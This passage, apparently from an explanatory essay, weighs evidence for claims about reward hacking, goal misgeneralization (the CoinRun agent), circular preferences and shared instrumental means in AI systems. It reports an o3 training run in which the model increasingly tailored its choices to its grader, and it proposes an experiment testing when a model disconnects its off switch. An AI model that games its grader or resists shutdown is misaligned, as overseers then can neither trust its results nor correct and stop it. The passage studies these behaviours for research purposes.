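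The claim about flawed rewards has the best support, because researchers have repeatedly seen a reward rise while quality fell. The evidence for the claim about good behaviour elsewhere is mixed, and the CoinRun agent shows that this claim can fail even with a suitable reward. For the claim about avoidable losses, larger models have fewer circular preferences, but this is only a correlation. To test for causation, an experimenter would have to penalize a specific loss and see whether it becomes rarer.

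The closest evidence for shared means may come from the training run of o3. Pleasing the grader helps in almost every task, and the model's beliefs about its grader affected its choices much more as training went on. That fits the claim, but the experiment did not test whether the model would gather resources or resist shutdown. To test resistance to shutdown, researchers could make a model choose between finishing a task and leaving its off switch connected, then vary the value of the task. The value at which the model first disconnects the switch would measure the size of the incentive, which the theorems do not determine.
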